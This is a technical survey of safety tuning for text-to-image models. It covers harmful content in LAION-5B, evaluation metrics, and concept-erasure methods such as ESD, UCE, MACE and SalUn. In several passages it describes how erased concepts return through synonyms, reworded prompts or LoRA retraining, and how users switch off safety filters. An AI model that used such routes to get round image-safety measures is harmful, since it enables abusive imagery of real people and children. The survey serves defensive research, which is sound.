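# Safety tuning of text-to-image models trained on scraped web data: how well it works and how long it lasts

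## Text-to-image models, scraped training data and unsafe images

A text-to-image model is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Well-known examples are Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL·E. These models learn from huge collections of images paired with text, which software usually gathers from the open web. Automatic checks remove some of the images, but they make mistakes. The remaining data is weakly curated and includes pornography, gore, hateful symbols and, in at least one documented case, photographs of child sexual abuse. A model trained on it can produce many images that its developers don't want it to make.

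Developers can try to prevent unsafe images by filtering the data before training, by adding a safety filter (a separate classifier that blocks prompts or images), or by post-hoc safety tuning, which changes the trained model's weights (the numbers set during training). Researchers disagree about how much of an unwanted ability this tuning removes and how long the effect lasts once other people can probe or retrain the model.

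### How a prompt becomes an image

During training, software adds a known amount of random noise to an image, and a diffusion model learns to predict that noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise, predicts the noise in it, subtracts a little of that prediction, and repeats, typically for 25 to 1,000 steps.

Adding and removing noise pixel by pixel takes a lot of computation. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) moved both steps into a compressed space, and Stable Diffusion is based on their design. An autoencoder, a network that learns to shrink images and restore them, turns each training image into a smaller grid of numbers called a latent. With a reduction factor of 8, one of those they tried, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64. The model adds and removes noise in this grid,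 and the autoencoder then expands the finished latent into a picture.

Two more parts complete the model. A text encoder converts the prompt into a list of vectors, c. A denoising network (in the early versions of Stable Diffusion a U-Net, named for its shape) takes the noisy latent z, the step number t and the text vectors, and returns its estimate of the noise, ε̂. Training makes the average of this quantity as small as possible, where ε is the noise that the software really added:

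‖ε − ε̂(z, t, c)‖²

Developers usually train only the denoising network from scratch and use a pretrained text encoder and autoencoder (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*). The text encoder, which processes the prompt, has therefore often been trained on a different dataset than the denoising network, which generates the image.

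The prompt steers the picture through cross-attention layers inside the denoising network. At each such layer the network computes a "query" vector Q for every location in the image, and a "key" K and a "value" V for every piece of the prompt. The layer's output is

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

where d is the length of the vectors. The product QKᵀ scores how well each location matches each piece of text, the softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and each location then receives a weighted mix of the text's values. A patch of the latent that is turning into a hat draws mostly on the word "hat". In the early Stable Diffusion models the text has no other way into the picture, which makes the small matrices that produce K and V an obvious target for anyone who wants to cut the link between a word and an image.

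On its own this conditioning tends to be too weak, and models strengthen it with a trick that Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training the software randomly discards the caption some of the time, so a single network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without one. When making an image, the model computes both predictions and exaggerates the difference:

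ε̃(z, c) = (1 + w) · ε̂(z, c) − w · ε̂(z)

With w = 0 this is the ordinary prediction for the prompt. As w grows, the images fit the prompt more closely but vary less. Many papers write the same formula with a guidance scale s = 1 + w, as ε̂(z) + s · (ε̂(z, c) − ε̂(z)). This form shows more plainly that the result starts at the prediction without a prompt and moves towards the prediction with the prompt, by s times the distance between them.

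The same calculation can steer an image away from an unwanted concept at every step if that concept replaces the empty prompt. Users know this as a negative prompt. It works only because the network can already generate the concept, and the same is true of any safety method that steers using what the model has learned about unsafe content.

### LAION-5B

Most commercial developers do not disclose their training data, but Stable Diffusion was trained on a public dataset, LAION-5B, which the German non-profit LAION (Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network) released in 2022. It lists 5.85 billion image-caption pairs: 2.32 billion with English text, 2.26 billion in other languages and 1.27 billion in no detectable language. The dataset provides captions, some scores and links to the images, but not the images themselves, so anyone who trains on it has to download them.

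Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) built the LAION-5B dataset from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, by extracting every image that had alt-text, the description a web page supplies for readers who cannot see the picture. They dropped pairs with fewer than five characters of text or under 5 kilobytes of image data. They then used CLIP, an OpenAI model that maps images and text into a shared space, to measure how well each pair matched, and discarded English pairs with a similarity below 0.28 and all others below 0.26. This step cut about 50 billion candidates by roughly 90%. Because it tests whether the caption fits the picture, an accurately captioned pornographic image passes.

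Schuhmann and colleagues relied on other automatic tools to handle harmful content. They tried to filter out illegal material with CLIP, but they tagged pornography and other offensive images and left them in so that researchers could decide what to exclude. The pornography classifier flagged 3% of the images, or about 175 million. They warned that harmful images would probably slip past the filters, and recommended the dataset for academic research only.

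Stable Diffusion's developers kept the tagged images in the training data, though version 2.0 later left out those with high scores. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) showed that the model reproduced a skew in the scraped data. Of the 100 images in the English part of LAION-5B closest to the neutral phrase "japanese body", 90% showed explicit nudity, against an average of 22% for the 50 countries checked. When Stable Diffusion generated 100 images for each country from the same phrase, with the nationality changed, more than 75% of those for Japan showed nudity, against an average of 35%.

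### The audit and the cleaned release

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied the abuse of online platforms, published an audit of LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) compared fingerprints of the linked images with databases of known abuse images, and used classifiers to find candidates that were not in the databases. According to the Observatory's summary, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers never viewed the material, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where it could. The audit found 3,226 suspected images, and outside parties validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*.

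LAION withdrew the dataset at once. On 30 August 2024, LAION (2024) released a replacement, Re-LAION-5B, with 5,526,641,167 pairs. It had checked the old dataset against about 16 million fingerprints from the Canadian Centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that does similar work, and against a further list from Stanford. It removed 2,236 links, including Stanford's 1,008. The stricter of Re-LAION-5B's two versions, "research-safe", also leaves out most of the images that the pornography classifier had flagged, about 3% of the original.

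How much abuse material LAION-5B held is still somewhat uncertain. LAION treats 2,236 as an upper bound and cites it against claims of many thousands. Thiel, in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, said his gut feeling was two to five times what the audit had found. The two estimates conflict less than they seem to, because LAION's bound covers only images that child-protection bodies had already catalogued, and a new image has no fingerprint on any list. About 30% of the links Thiel checked were also dead by then, so an audit that has to fetch the pictures cannot examine some of what the early models learned from. Both sides agree on the practical lesson, which LAION stated as its own conclusion, that the best current filters alone could not keep such material out of a web-scale dataset.

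### Why deleting the illegal images is not enough

Even a model trained on perfectly cleaned data could produce AI CSAM, meaning abuse material made wholly or partly with AI, because it can combine things that it has only seen separately. For example, a decent model will draw a teapot made of moss whether or not its training data contained one. This ability, called composition, is most of what makes the technology useful, and it applies equally to lawful and unlawful combinations.

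United States law defines CSAM as a visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct involving a person under 18. Creţu and colleagues point out that a broad scrape of the web contains plenty of lawful material for both parts of that definition, namely adult pornography and ordinary photographs of children, and that this material remains even after every illegal image is removed. Fortune (2023) reported that before the Stanford audit, anti-abuse researchers had assumed models could produce CSAM only by combining the two concepts. The audit showed that some models had also been trained on actual abuse images. According to the passage of the report quoted by 404 Media, those images probably had some influence beyond what combining the concepts would give anyway, and repeated copies of one image could reinforce the likeness of a particular victim.

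Removing the known images is still worthwhile, because holding them is a crime in many places and the people in them have good reason to want them gone. But removing 2,236 links out of 5.85 billion doesn't remove a model's ability to generate such images, which comes from other data. The same applies to non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), sexual images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. To generate it, a model needs only a concept of nudity and a person's likeness, and it can learn both from images that are legal to hold.

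This makes safety tuning difficult. Developers often need to prevent a combination of concepts, but they can identify and weaken only the individual concepts, at least one of which usually has innocent uses.

### What an adversary can reach

Whether a safeguard holds depends on what the person attacking it is able to touch, and evaluations differ a great deal on this point.

With what security researchers call black-box access, a user can only type prompts into a website or application and get images back. The company sees each request, can filter both prompts and images, and can close the user's account.

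An adversary who can read the model's weights can run it privately and see every internal value. A program can use those values to calculate which small change to an input would bring the output closer to a target, whereas a black-box user has to guess. The adversary can also choose the random starting noise. Many published robustness tests assume this level of access but do not let the tester modify the tuned model.

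Adversaries have the most freedom when they can change the model's weights. They can keep training the model, commonly with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small add-on file and leaves the original weights fixed. According to Creţu and colleagues, an efficient run typically takes under an hour on a small graphics processor. They can also switch off a safety filter that came with the model.

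Publishing a model with open weights lets people both read and change them, so the middle level, reading without changing, is mostly found in experiments. The distinction still matters because a defence that works against a search for clever prompts may fail after an hour of training, and a paper that tested only the prompt search provides no evidence about training. Some companies also sell fine-tuning as a service, which lets customers change a model whose weights they cannot read.

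### Counting unsafe images

To test whether tuning works, researchers need prompts that tend to produce unsafe images and a way to judge thousands of images. The most common set of prompts is I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), which Schramowski and colleagues released with *Safe Latent Diffusion*. They searched a public gallery of Stable Diffusion images for 26 keywords and phrases covering seven categories (hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity). For each keyword or phrase, they collected the prompts behind up to 250 results, which left 4,703 prompts after they removed duplicates. Stable Diffusion 1.4 made ten images for every prompt, and the classifiers flagged 39% of them, ranging from 34% for harassment and illegal activity to 52% for shocking images. Only 1.5% of the prompts counted as toxic text, so a filter that looks for bad words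 would have stopped almost none of the flagged images.

The prompts in I2P come from ordinary users who were not trying to defeat a defence, so a good score mainly shows that a model has stopped producing unsafe images in normal use.

That 39% also depends on how two programs classify images. NudeNet detects exposed body parts, and Q16 compares an image's CLIP representation with learned descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable content. Researchers usually count an image as unsafe if either program flags it. In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested both programs and six other classifiers on about 10,000 images that they had labelled by hand. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged images that are unsafe with the share of unsafe images that get flagged; 1 is perfect. On sexual images, NudeNet scored 0.65 for real photographs and 0.60 for AI-generated pictures.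 The NudeNet and Q16 pair scored 0.665 across the categories they cover. GPT-4V, a general-purpose OpenAI model that can interpret images, did best at 0.71. Classifiers trained only on real photographs did worse on artistic images, which AI models produce in large numbers.

Part of the problem is that people also disagree. The annotators' agreement was 0.47 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

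These errors matter most for the models that look safest. For hateful images Qu and colleagues found that Q16 wrongly flagged 16.6% of harmless pictures and missed 30.6% of hateful ones. If the true share of hateful images is p, the share flagged will be

0.694p + 0.166(1 − p)

A model that makes no unsafe images would still score 16.6%, and one that makes 5% would score 19.2%. The error rates behind these figures come from test images that the researchers found by searching for unsafe keywords, so the harmless ones often resembled unsafe ones. The false-positive rate is probably lower on everyday pictures. Schramowski and colleagues put the false-positive rate of their own pipeline at roughly 9%, about the same as the score of their strongest setting. If two defences both score below roughly the false-positive rate, the difference between them may be noise.

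Comparing numbers across papers is harder still, since each team picks its own cut-off for NudeNet's confidence score. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) sets it at 0.6, while *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 0.8 to limit false alarms. The second paper adds that a low flag rate does not establish that the image still shows what the user asked for. For example, a model that returned a blank grey image for every prompt would get a perfect safety score.

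Another problem is that NudeNet, the field's standard tool for measuring the damage done by careless scraping, was itself trained on carelessly scraped images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection examined the roughly 700,000 images in the training dataset and found nearly 680 that it knew or suspected to be abuse material or otherwise harmful images of minors, as it reported in *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*. More than 250 academic works had cited or used the dataset or a classifier trained on it.

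To check whether safety tuning has damaged a model's ordinary output, researchers report two measures of quality on harmless prompts. The CLIP score is the similarity that CLIP assigns to a prompt and the resulting image, and higher is better. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares the statistics of image features in a large batch of generated pictures with those in a batch of real photographs, and lower is better. Neither measure closely matches human judgement. At the strongest setting of *Safe Latent Diffusion*, FID worsened from 14.43 to 18.76, but about 64% of the judgements in a user study rated the altered images equal to or better than the originals. Both measures also average over ordinary subjects, so they can hide damage limited to a narrow range of subjects.

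### One try and many tries

The usual measure for hostile prompts is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the unwanted image. Papers define an attempt differently, so the rate needs careful reading. Suppose a tuned model produces an unsafe image 10% of the time. If the tester generates one image per prompt, the attack success rate is 10%. If the tester generates ten and counts the prompt as a success when any of them is unsafe, the rate is about 65%.

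The formula behind that jump is short. If one try succeeds with probability r, it fails with probability 1 − r, and n independent tries all fail with probability (1 − r)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − r)^n

Solving for n gives the number of tries needed to reach a chosen chance of success:

| Success rate per try (r) | Tries for a 50% chance | Tries for a 95% chance |
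|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 14 |
| 0.05 | 14 | 59 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 693 | 2,995 |

For small r, the last column is close to 3/r. A defence that cuts the success rate from 20% to 1% therefore multiplies the adversary's work by about twenty. Sending 299 suspicious requests to a hosted service may well get an account closed, but generating 299 images on a private machine takes only about 25 minutes, assuming five seconds per image.

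Treating attempts as independent is a simplification. New random noise gives a fresh draw for a given prompt, but some prompts succeed more often than others. An average of 1% might mean that every prompt produces an unsafe image about once in a hundred tries, or that one prompt in a hundred produces one every time. In the second case, an adversary who finds such a prompt can reuse it without searching again.

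Creţu and colleagues turn this into a standard that a developer could in principle aim for. Let t₁ be the time needed to adapt the model, t₂ the time to make and check one image, and Q the number of tries needed for a chosen chance of success. The safeguard is adequate against a given adversary if

t₁ + t₂ × Q ≥ t_max

where t_max is some period long enough to count as failure, such as 20 years. For a hosted model t₁ is normally zero and everything depends on making Q enormous. With open weights the defence has to raise t₁, ideally until adapting the model costs about as much as training a new one.

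This standard is demanding. An adversary who generates an image every five seconds can make about 126 million tries in 20 years, so keeping the chance of success over that period to 95% would require a success rate of about one in 42 million per try. No benchmark comes close to measuring a rate that low. If a model produced no unsafe images on all 4,703 I2P prompts, with one image per prompt, the result would establish, at 95% confidence, only that its failure rate on prompts of that kind is below about 0.064%. At a rate of 0.064%, a user with a private copy could expect to get an unsafe image within a working day.

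## The case for erasing concepts from a trained model

Concept erasure is safety tuning applied after training to remove a single concept, such as nudity or a living artist's style. It changes the model's weights so that the model no longer generates the concept when prompted for it. Many papers call this unlearning.

### Why edit a finished model

*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska et al., 2023) made the case for erasure that later work mostly repeats. It begins with the drawbacks of retraining. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 removed explicit images from the data and trained again from scratch, which took about 150,000 GPU-hours, or some 17 years on a single GPU. On the 4,703 I2P prompts, a nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. Users also complained that ordinary pictures had got worse. It is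 hard to tell how much the filtering contributed to either change, because hardly anyone can afford to repeat a training run of that size as a control.

Some objections also arise only after a model is released. Artists found out that Stable Diffusion could imitate them only after people began typing their names into it, and some sued. A developer cannot filter training data for an objection that nobody has raised yet, and retraining the model after each new one is impractical.

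Another reason to target the model's ability to produce a concept, rather than the training data, is that erasure needs only a description of the concept. Older unlearning methods try to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain training images, so someone has to identify those images first. But a model learns nudity, or a painter's style, from a large and unknown part of a web scrape.

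Another reason to erase a concept from the weights is that users then have no separate safety component to turn off. The first public version of Stable Diffusion came with a safety filter, but anyone running the model on their own machine can disable it. They can also disable methods that steer the model away from unsafe content while it generates, such as Safe Latent Diffusion. Gandikota and colleagues concluded that users could not get round the erasure even with access to the weights, and that a developer could therefore distribute an edited model safely. Their argument does not fully support that conclusion, because having nothing to turn off does not prevent users from finding another prompt that produces the concept or from training it back in. Their experiments included some reworded prompts, but they did not try to retrain the concept.

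The weaker claim, that an edit takes little compute and remains in every copy of the model file, has held up well enough that researchers still make it. In *HOSE*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) give much the same reasons for changing the weights. Outside filters miss images and users can bypass them, while retraining a large model is often impractical.

### Erased Stable Diffusion

The method that Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues proposed, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), needs no images. The original model supplies the training signal.

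Let P*(x) be the probability that the original model produces an image x, and P*(c | x) the probability that the concept c describes that image. The aim is a new model that makes images less often the better they fit c:

P(x) ∝ P*(x) / P*(c | x)^η

The number η sets the strength of the erasure. With η = 1, the odds of generating an image that fits the concept with probability 0.9, rather than one that fits it with probability 0.01, fall by a factor of 90.

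Nobody can compute P*(c | x) directly, but Bayes' rule turns it into P*(x | c) · P*(c) / P*(x). Taking logarithms, and then the gradient with respect to the image, removes P*(c), which does not depend on x:

∇ log P(x) = ∇ log P*(x) − η [∇ log P*(x | c) − ∇ log P*(x)]

These gradients are things a diffusion model can estimate. At any given noise level its noise prediction is the gradient of the log probability multiplied by a negative constant, and since the constant is the same for every term, predictions can replace the gradients throughout. Write ε*(z, c) for the frozen original's prediction with the concept's name as the prompt, ε*(z) for its prediction with an empty prompt, and ε̂(z, c) for the prediction of the copy being tuned. The target is then

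ε̂(z, c) ← ε*(z) − η [ε*(z, c) − ε*(z)]

The difference in brackets is what the concept's name adds to the prediction, and ESD subtracts it. Suppose that at one point in the latent grid the original model predicts 0.2 for the empty prompt and 0.5 for "nudity". With η = 1, the tuned copy should learn to predict −0.1 for "nudity", which is as far below 0.2 as the original prediction was above it.

This is nearly the same arithmetic as a negative prompt, but ESD does the subtraction during training and stores the result in the model's weights. A negative prompt repeats the subtraction each time someone generates an image, and the user can leave it out.

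Each training step goes as follows. The tuned copy partly denoises a random start under the concept's name, which gives a noisy latent z. The frozen original makes its two predictions for that latent, and the software combines them into the target. It then adjusts the tuned copy to reduce the squared error, which *FlowErase-RL* (2026), a later paper that uses ESD as a baseline, writes (in slightly different symbols) as

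‖ε̂(z, c) − (ε*(z) − η [ε*(z, c) − ε*(z)])‖²

Gandikota and colleagues ran 1,000 such steps with one latent at a time.

Guidance, the trick that exaggerates the effect of a prompt, then works in the developer's favour. If the tuned copy hits its target exactly and its empty-prompt prediction stays where it was, putting the new prediction into the guidance formula gives

ε*(z) − s · η [ε*(z, c) − ε*(z)]

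The ESD tests used a guidance scale of 7.5, so even η = 1 pushes the picture away from the concept by 7.5 times the original difference. A modest edit can therefore have a large effect on pictures generated from the prompt used to train it.

### Cross-attention or everything else

The same target has quite different effects depending on which weights may change. The cross-attention layers' contribution depends on the words of the prompt, while the other layers help to draw a car whether or not the prompt contains the word "car". Gandikota and colleagues called the version that tunes only cross-attention ESD-x, and the version that tunes the rest of the denoising network ESD-u, for "unconditional".

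"Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models" recommends ESD-x for an artist's style. Erasing Van Gogh with ESD-u also removed traces of his manner from pictures in the styles of other painters, while ESD-x mainly affected prompts that named him. For nudity the paper recommends ESD-u, because many of the prompts that produce nudity never mention it. At η = 3, ESD-u cut the share of flagged images on the sexual prompts in I2P from 35% to 12%, while ESD-x cut it only to 23%.

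ESD-u at η = 1 reduced the number of images with exposed body parts from 796 to 134, a larger reduction than full retraining had achieved. Stronger settings removed slightly more nudity but did much more damage to the model's other images. At η = 1, 3 and 10, nudity detections fell by 83%, 88% and 92%, while a classifier's accuracy on generated pictures of ten kinds of harmless object fell by 7%, 14% and 34%.

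To test the erasure of artists' styles, the researchers showed 13 participants five real works by an artist and one more image, and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how confident they were that it was by the same artist. Genuine works averaged only 3.85. Stable Diffusion's imitations scored 3.21, slightly above real paintings by similar artists, and fell to 1.12 after ESD-x erased the style. Images in styles that had not been erased scored 2.92, so erasing one style did some damage to others. The panel was small, but the drop from 3.21 to 1.12 is far outside its margin of error.

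Whole classes of objects were harder to erase. The team erased ten classes, one per model, and used a classifier to check the images. Before tuning, the classifier recognised the intended object in 78.2% of images. On average, erasure cut this to 12.6% for the erased class, but also to 63.2% for the other nine. Erasing "French horn" removed it almost completely but lowered accuracy on the other classes to 49.4%. After the team erased "church", the classifier still recognised a church in 54.2% of images, because the tuning had removed the crosses but not the buildings.

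### Unified Concept Editing

ESD still needs a little training. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) introduced UCE, which calculates the new weights in a single step without training and takes less than a minute.

It works on the small matrices in cross-attention that turn each text vector c into a key or a value. Call one of these matrices W₀ before the edit and W after it. The developer draws up a list E of concepts to change, each with a target output v*, and a list K of concepts to keep. To erase an artist, the target is whatever the old matrix produced for a neutral word such as "art". For nudity it is the output for an empty prompt. The best new matrix is the one that minimises

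Σ_E ‖Wc − v*‖² + Σ_K ‖Wc − W₀c‖²

The first sum penalises outputs that miss their new targets, and the second penalises any change to the concepts on the keep list. This is ordinary least squares, the method used to fit a line through scattered points. Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives

Σ_E (Wc − v*)cᵀ + Σ_K (Wc − W₀c)cᵀ = 0

and collecting the terms that contain W on one side leads to the solution:

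W = (Σ_E v*cᵀ + Σ_K W₀ccᵀ) (Σ_E ccᵀ + Σ_K ccᵀ)⁻¹

The inverse exists only if the vectors on the two lists together span the text space. Short lists do not span it, so UCE adds one vector along each axis to the keep list. It then repeats the calculation for every key and value matrix the developer wants to edit.

An earlier method, TIME, used a similar formula but resisted changes in all directions equally. UCE lets the developer choose which neighbouring concepts to protect. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), it applies to any architecture whose cross-attention uses linear projections of this kind.

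### A worked example in three dimensions

Suppose text vectors have only three numbers and the original matrix W₀ is the identity, so it leaves each vector unchanged. The concept to erase is (1, 0, 0), and its target is (0, 0, 0). The concepts to keep are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

In the first bracket of the solution, the erased concept contributes nothing because its target is zero, and the two kept concepts contribute a one each on the diagonal. In the second bracket all three concepts contribute, which gives the identity matrix, and inverting that changes nothing. So the new matrix is

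| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

It does exactly what the developer asked. The vector (1, 0, 0) comes out as zero and the two kept vectors come out untouched.

Now take a synonym at (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length 1, like the others, and partly overlaps with the erased concept. The new matrix sends it to (0, 0, 0.8). The edit has removed the part along the erased direction, but the rest, four fifths of the original length, still affects the image.

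The obvious response is to put the synonym on the erase list as well, also with a target of zero. Then the requests conflict, because the synonym shares its third coordinate with a concept that the developer wants to keep. Solving the formula again gives these outputs:

| Input | Wanted output | Output with only (1, 0, 0) erased | Output with the synonym erased too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased concept (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, −0.24) |
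| Synonym (0.6, 0, 0.8) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0.8) | (0, 0, 0.4) |
| Kept concept (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Kept concept (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0.68) |

Least squares compromises between competing goals, so half of the synonym's remaining output survives, a harmless concept loses about a third of its strength, and the original erasure is no longer exact.

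Wei and colleagues object to UCE for this reason. They argue that reweighting the two sums doesn't remove the compromise, because one setting spoils the images and another leaves the erasure incomplete. HOSE instead permits only edits that leave the kept concepts almost unchanged. In the small example, that rule would protect the harmless concept by holding the third axis at 1, but more of the synonym would remain, about 0.59 at the best available fit. HOSE reduced harmful images by 80% compared with the unedited model, though its developers acknowledge some loss of image quality. *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) keeps UCE's formula and repeats the edit on embeddings that still evoke the concept.

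Real models have text vectors with hundreds of numbers, many cross-attention layers and many nonlinear steps after them, so a leftover output of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of the pictures will show the concept. The same pattern does appear in practice, though. *Beyond Text Prompts* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) notes that one word or fixed prompt does not cover everything a concept means, and that related prompts in different words can bring an erased concept back. In one test, after UCE erased "automobile", a classifier recognised the concept in only 4.7% of the images prompted with that word, but in 37.3% of those prompted with three synonyms.

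Erasing one phrase with ESD can also weaken other phrases for the same concept. In a test with the Eiffel Tower, its developers erased paraphrases such as "a famous landmark of Paris" and then asked for the tower by name. The original model drew it in 79 of 100 images, and the edited models drew it in 38 on average, a drop of about half.

### What UCE achieved on ordinary prompts

UCE did much better on the ten object classes where ESD-u had done poorly. The classifier recognised the erased object in 2.6% of images on average. Accuracy on the other classes was 79.8%, slightly above the unedited model's 78.2%, even though none of them was on the keep list.

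UCE was weaker on nudity. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues measured a 49% reduction on the I2P prompts, compared with 64% for ESD-u. This fits the earlier finding that cross-attention edits have less effect on prompts that never name the concept, since UCE changes only cross-attention.

UCE is fast enough to erase long lists of concepts, but the compromise in its formula means that doing so damages the rest of the model. The team erased increasing numbers of artists from a set of 1,000 and kept the rest. With 100 artists erased, the CLIP score fell only from 31.32 to 30.08, and FID worsened from 14.49 to 15.09. With 500 erased, the CLIP score was 21.06 and FID was 72.40, and the model was failing at ordinary pictures unrelated to the artists.

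*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025), co-written by two of ESD's developers, later tested erasure on ten objects and three art styles. With plain prompts that named the erased concept, a classifier still recognised it in 4.4% of images after UCE, 3.6% after ESD-x and 1.0% after ESD-u. The team's probes recovered a good deal more.

### MACE and long lists of concepts

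A company that wants to protect public figures may need to erase a hundred names from a model at once without degrading its images of other people who share their first names. *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), short for "mass concept erasure", presents a method for doing this.

MACE first removes traces of the unwanted concept from the other words in a prompt. A text encoder mixes information between words, so the vector for one word carries traces of its neighbours. When the researchers replaced the vector for "puppy" with the one for the marker that ends the prompt, the model still drew a puppy. MACE therefore uses a formula much like UCE's, but applies it to the surrounding words. In a prompt about an airplane, it makes the other words produce the keys and values they would produce if the prompt were about, say, the sky.

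Next it trains a separate LoRA add-on for every concept. It generates eight images of the concept, marks where the concept appears in each, and trains the add-on for 50 steps to reduce attention from those areas to the concept's name. Most of this training covers the later part of denoising. In the early steps a portrait is still a vague face that could become almost anyone, so changes to those steps would affect Bill Murray as well as Bill Clinton. Finally, a second least-squares calculation merges all the add-ons into one set of weights.

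Lu, Wang and colleagues tested this on 100 celebrities to erase and 100 to keep. A face recogniser identified the erased ones in 4.3% of images, down from 96.5%, and the kept ones in 84.6%, down from 93.9%. The merging method matters a lot. When the team averaged the add-ons instead (and trained them evenly over all the denoising steps), recognition fell to 0.08% for the erased celebrities but also to 32.2% for the kept ones. Performance also declined as the number of erased names rose from 10 to 100, and the researchers expect trouble with thousands.

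They also compared MACE with the earlier methods. For the first three columns of results below, a classifier checked for one of ten everyday objects after that object was erased from the model. The last two count nudity detections on the I2P prompts after four phrases, such as "nudity" and "naked", were erased. The "explicit" column is a subtotal that excludes armpits, bellies, feet and men's chests.

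| Model | Erased object, asked for by name | Erased object, asked for by synonym | Other nine objects | All nudity detections | Explicit detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unedited | 98.6% | 83.6% | 98.6% | 743 | 320 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, retrained | not tested | not tested | not tested | 586 | 205 |
| ESD-x | 26.9% | 31.6% | 97.3% | 315 | 126 |
| ESD-u | 18.3% | 16.3% | 86.8% | 123 | 34 |
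| UCE | 13.5% | 23.2% | 98.5% | 182 | 51 |
| MACE | 8.5% | 10.5% | 97.4% | 111 | 27 |

MACE did best in its own developers' test, as one would expect, but its CLIP score on everyday prompts fell from 31.34 to 29.41, the largest drop of any method in the nudity comparison. The more useful finding is that all four edited models produced less nudity than the retrained model, version 2.1. That version is not the best example of retraining, though, because its developers filtered the data less aggressively than they had for 2.0.

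More than half of the "nudity" detected in the unedited model's images consists of armpits, bellies, feet and men's chests. A reduction in detections can therefore come partly from adding clothing to people in harmless images, such as beach scenes.

### SalUn and the choice of weights

ESD and UCE choose their layers by what those layers do. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, let the gradients decide. They run the model on images of the unwanted concept and work out how strongly the training error depends on each weight. Weights whose gradient is at or above a threshold, usually the median, get a mask value m of 1, and the rest get 0. Then

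new weight = old weight + m · change

so about half of the network stays exactly as it was.

To find the changes, SalUn shows the model a noisy image of the concept and trains its prediction under the concept's name, c, to match its prediction under some unrelated name, c′. It adds the usual training error on other images, weighted by β, to protect the rest of the model:

‖ε̂(z, c′) − ε̂(z, c)‖² + β · (ordinary error on the remaining data)

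If c is "church" and c′ is "golf ball", the word "church" gradually loses its meaning. When a random mask replaced the calculated one, a small test model produced noise when asked for the erased class and worse pictures of other classes.

Fan and colleagues tested SalUn on the same ten object classes used in the ESD and UCE papers and found that 99.8% of images no longer showed the erased class. On I2P, SalUn also produced fewer nudity detections than ESD in every category of body part. But they measured ESD's success on the objects at 99.4%, while the ESD paper reported the equivalent of 87.4%. For "church", the figures were 98.6% and 45.8%. The class names are the same and both teams used a ResNet-50 classifier, so the difference presumably comes from how each team set up ESD or generated the images. Because results for one method can vary this much between papers, small differences between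 methods reported in different papers mean very little.

SalUn can also greatly reduce image quality on harmless prompts. In a later comparison, a version with nudity erased produced no nudity on ordinary prompts, but its FID on harmless prompts was 31.1, against 14.0 for the unedited model (lower is better).

### VisualErase and the picture that should replace the old one

All of these methods specify what the model should stop doing, but most specify the alternative only in words or not at all. ESD, for example, trains the model away from nudity without specifying what it should generate instead. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) proposed training on pairs of images that show the wanted result directly. One image contains the concept, and the other is a copy edited to remove it, for example by adding clothes or changing the person's face, with everything else kept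 as close as possible to the original.

The target follows from the way diffusion models add noise. Let z₁ be the latent of the image with the concept and z₂ the latent of its edited partner. The software adds noise ε to the first one:

z = α · z₁ + σ · ε

where α and σ set the proportions of picture and noise at that step. Any noise prediction ε̂ implies a clean picture, namely (z − σ · ε̂)/α. Setting that picture equal to z₂ and solving for the prediction gives

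target = (z − α · z₂)/σ = ε + (α/σ)(z₁ − z₂)

In the second form, the last term is zero wherever the two pictures match, so the target is just the true noise, as in normal training. Where they differ, the target treats the unwanted content as if it were noise to remove.

VisualErase trains the model towards this target twice, once with the image's prompt and once with an empty prompt, so the change does not depend on the prompt. A third term keeps the model's predictions for the edited pictures close to those of the frozen original. Erasing Van Gogh's style raised FID from 14.0 to 22.0 without that term and to 14.7 with it.

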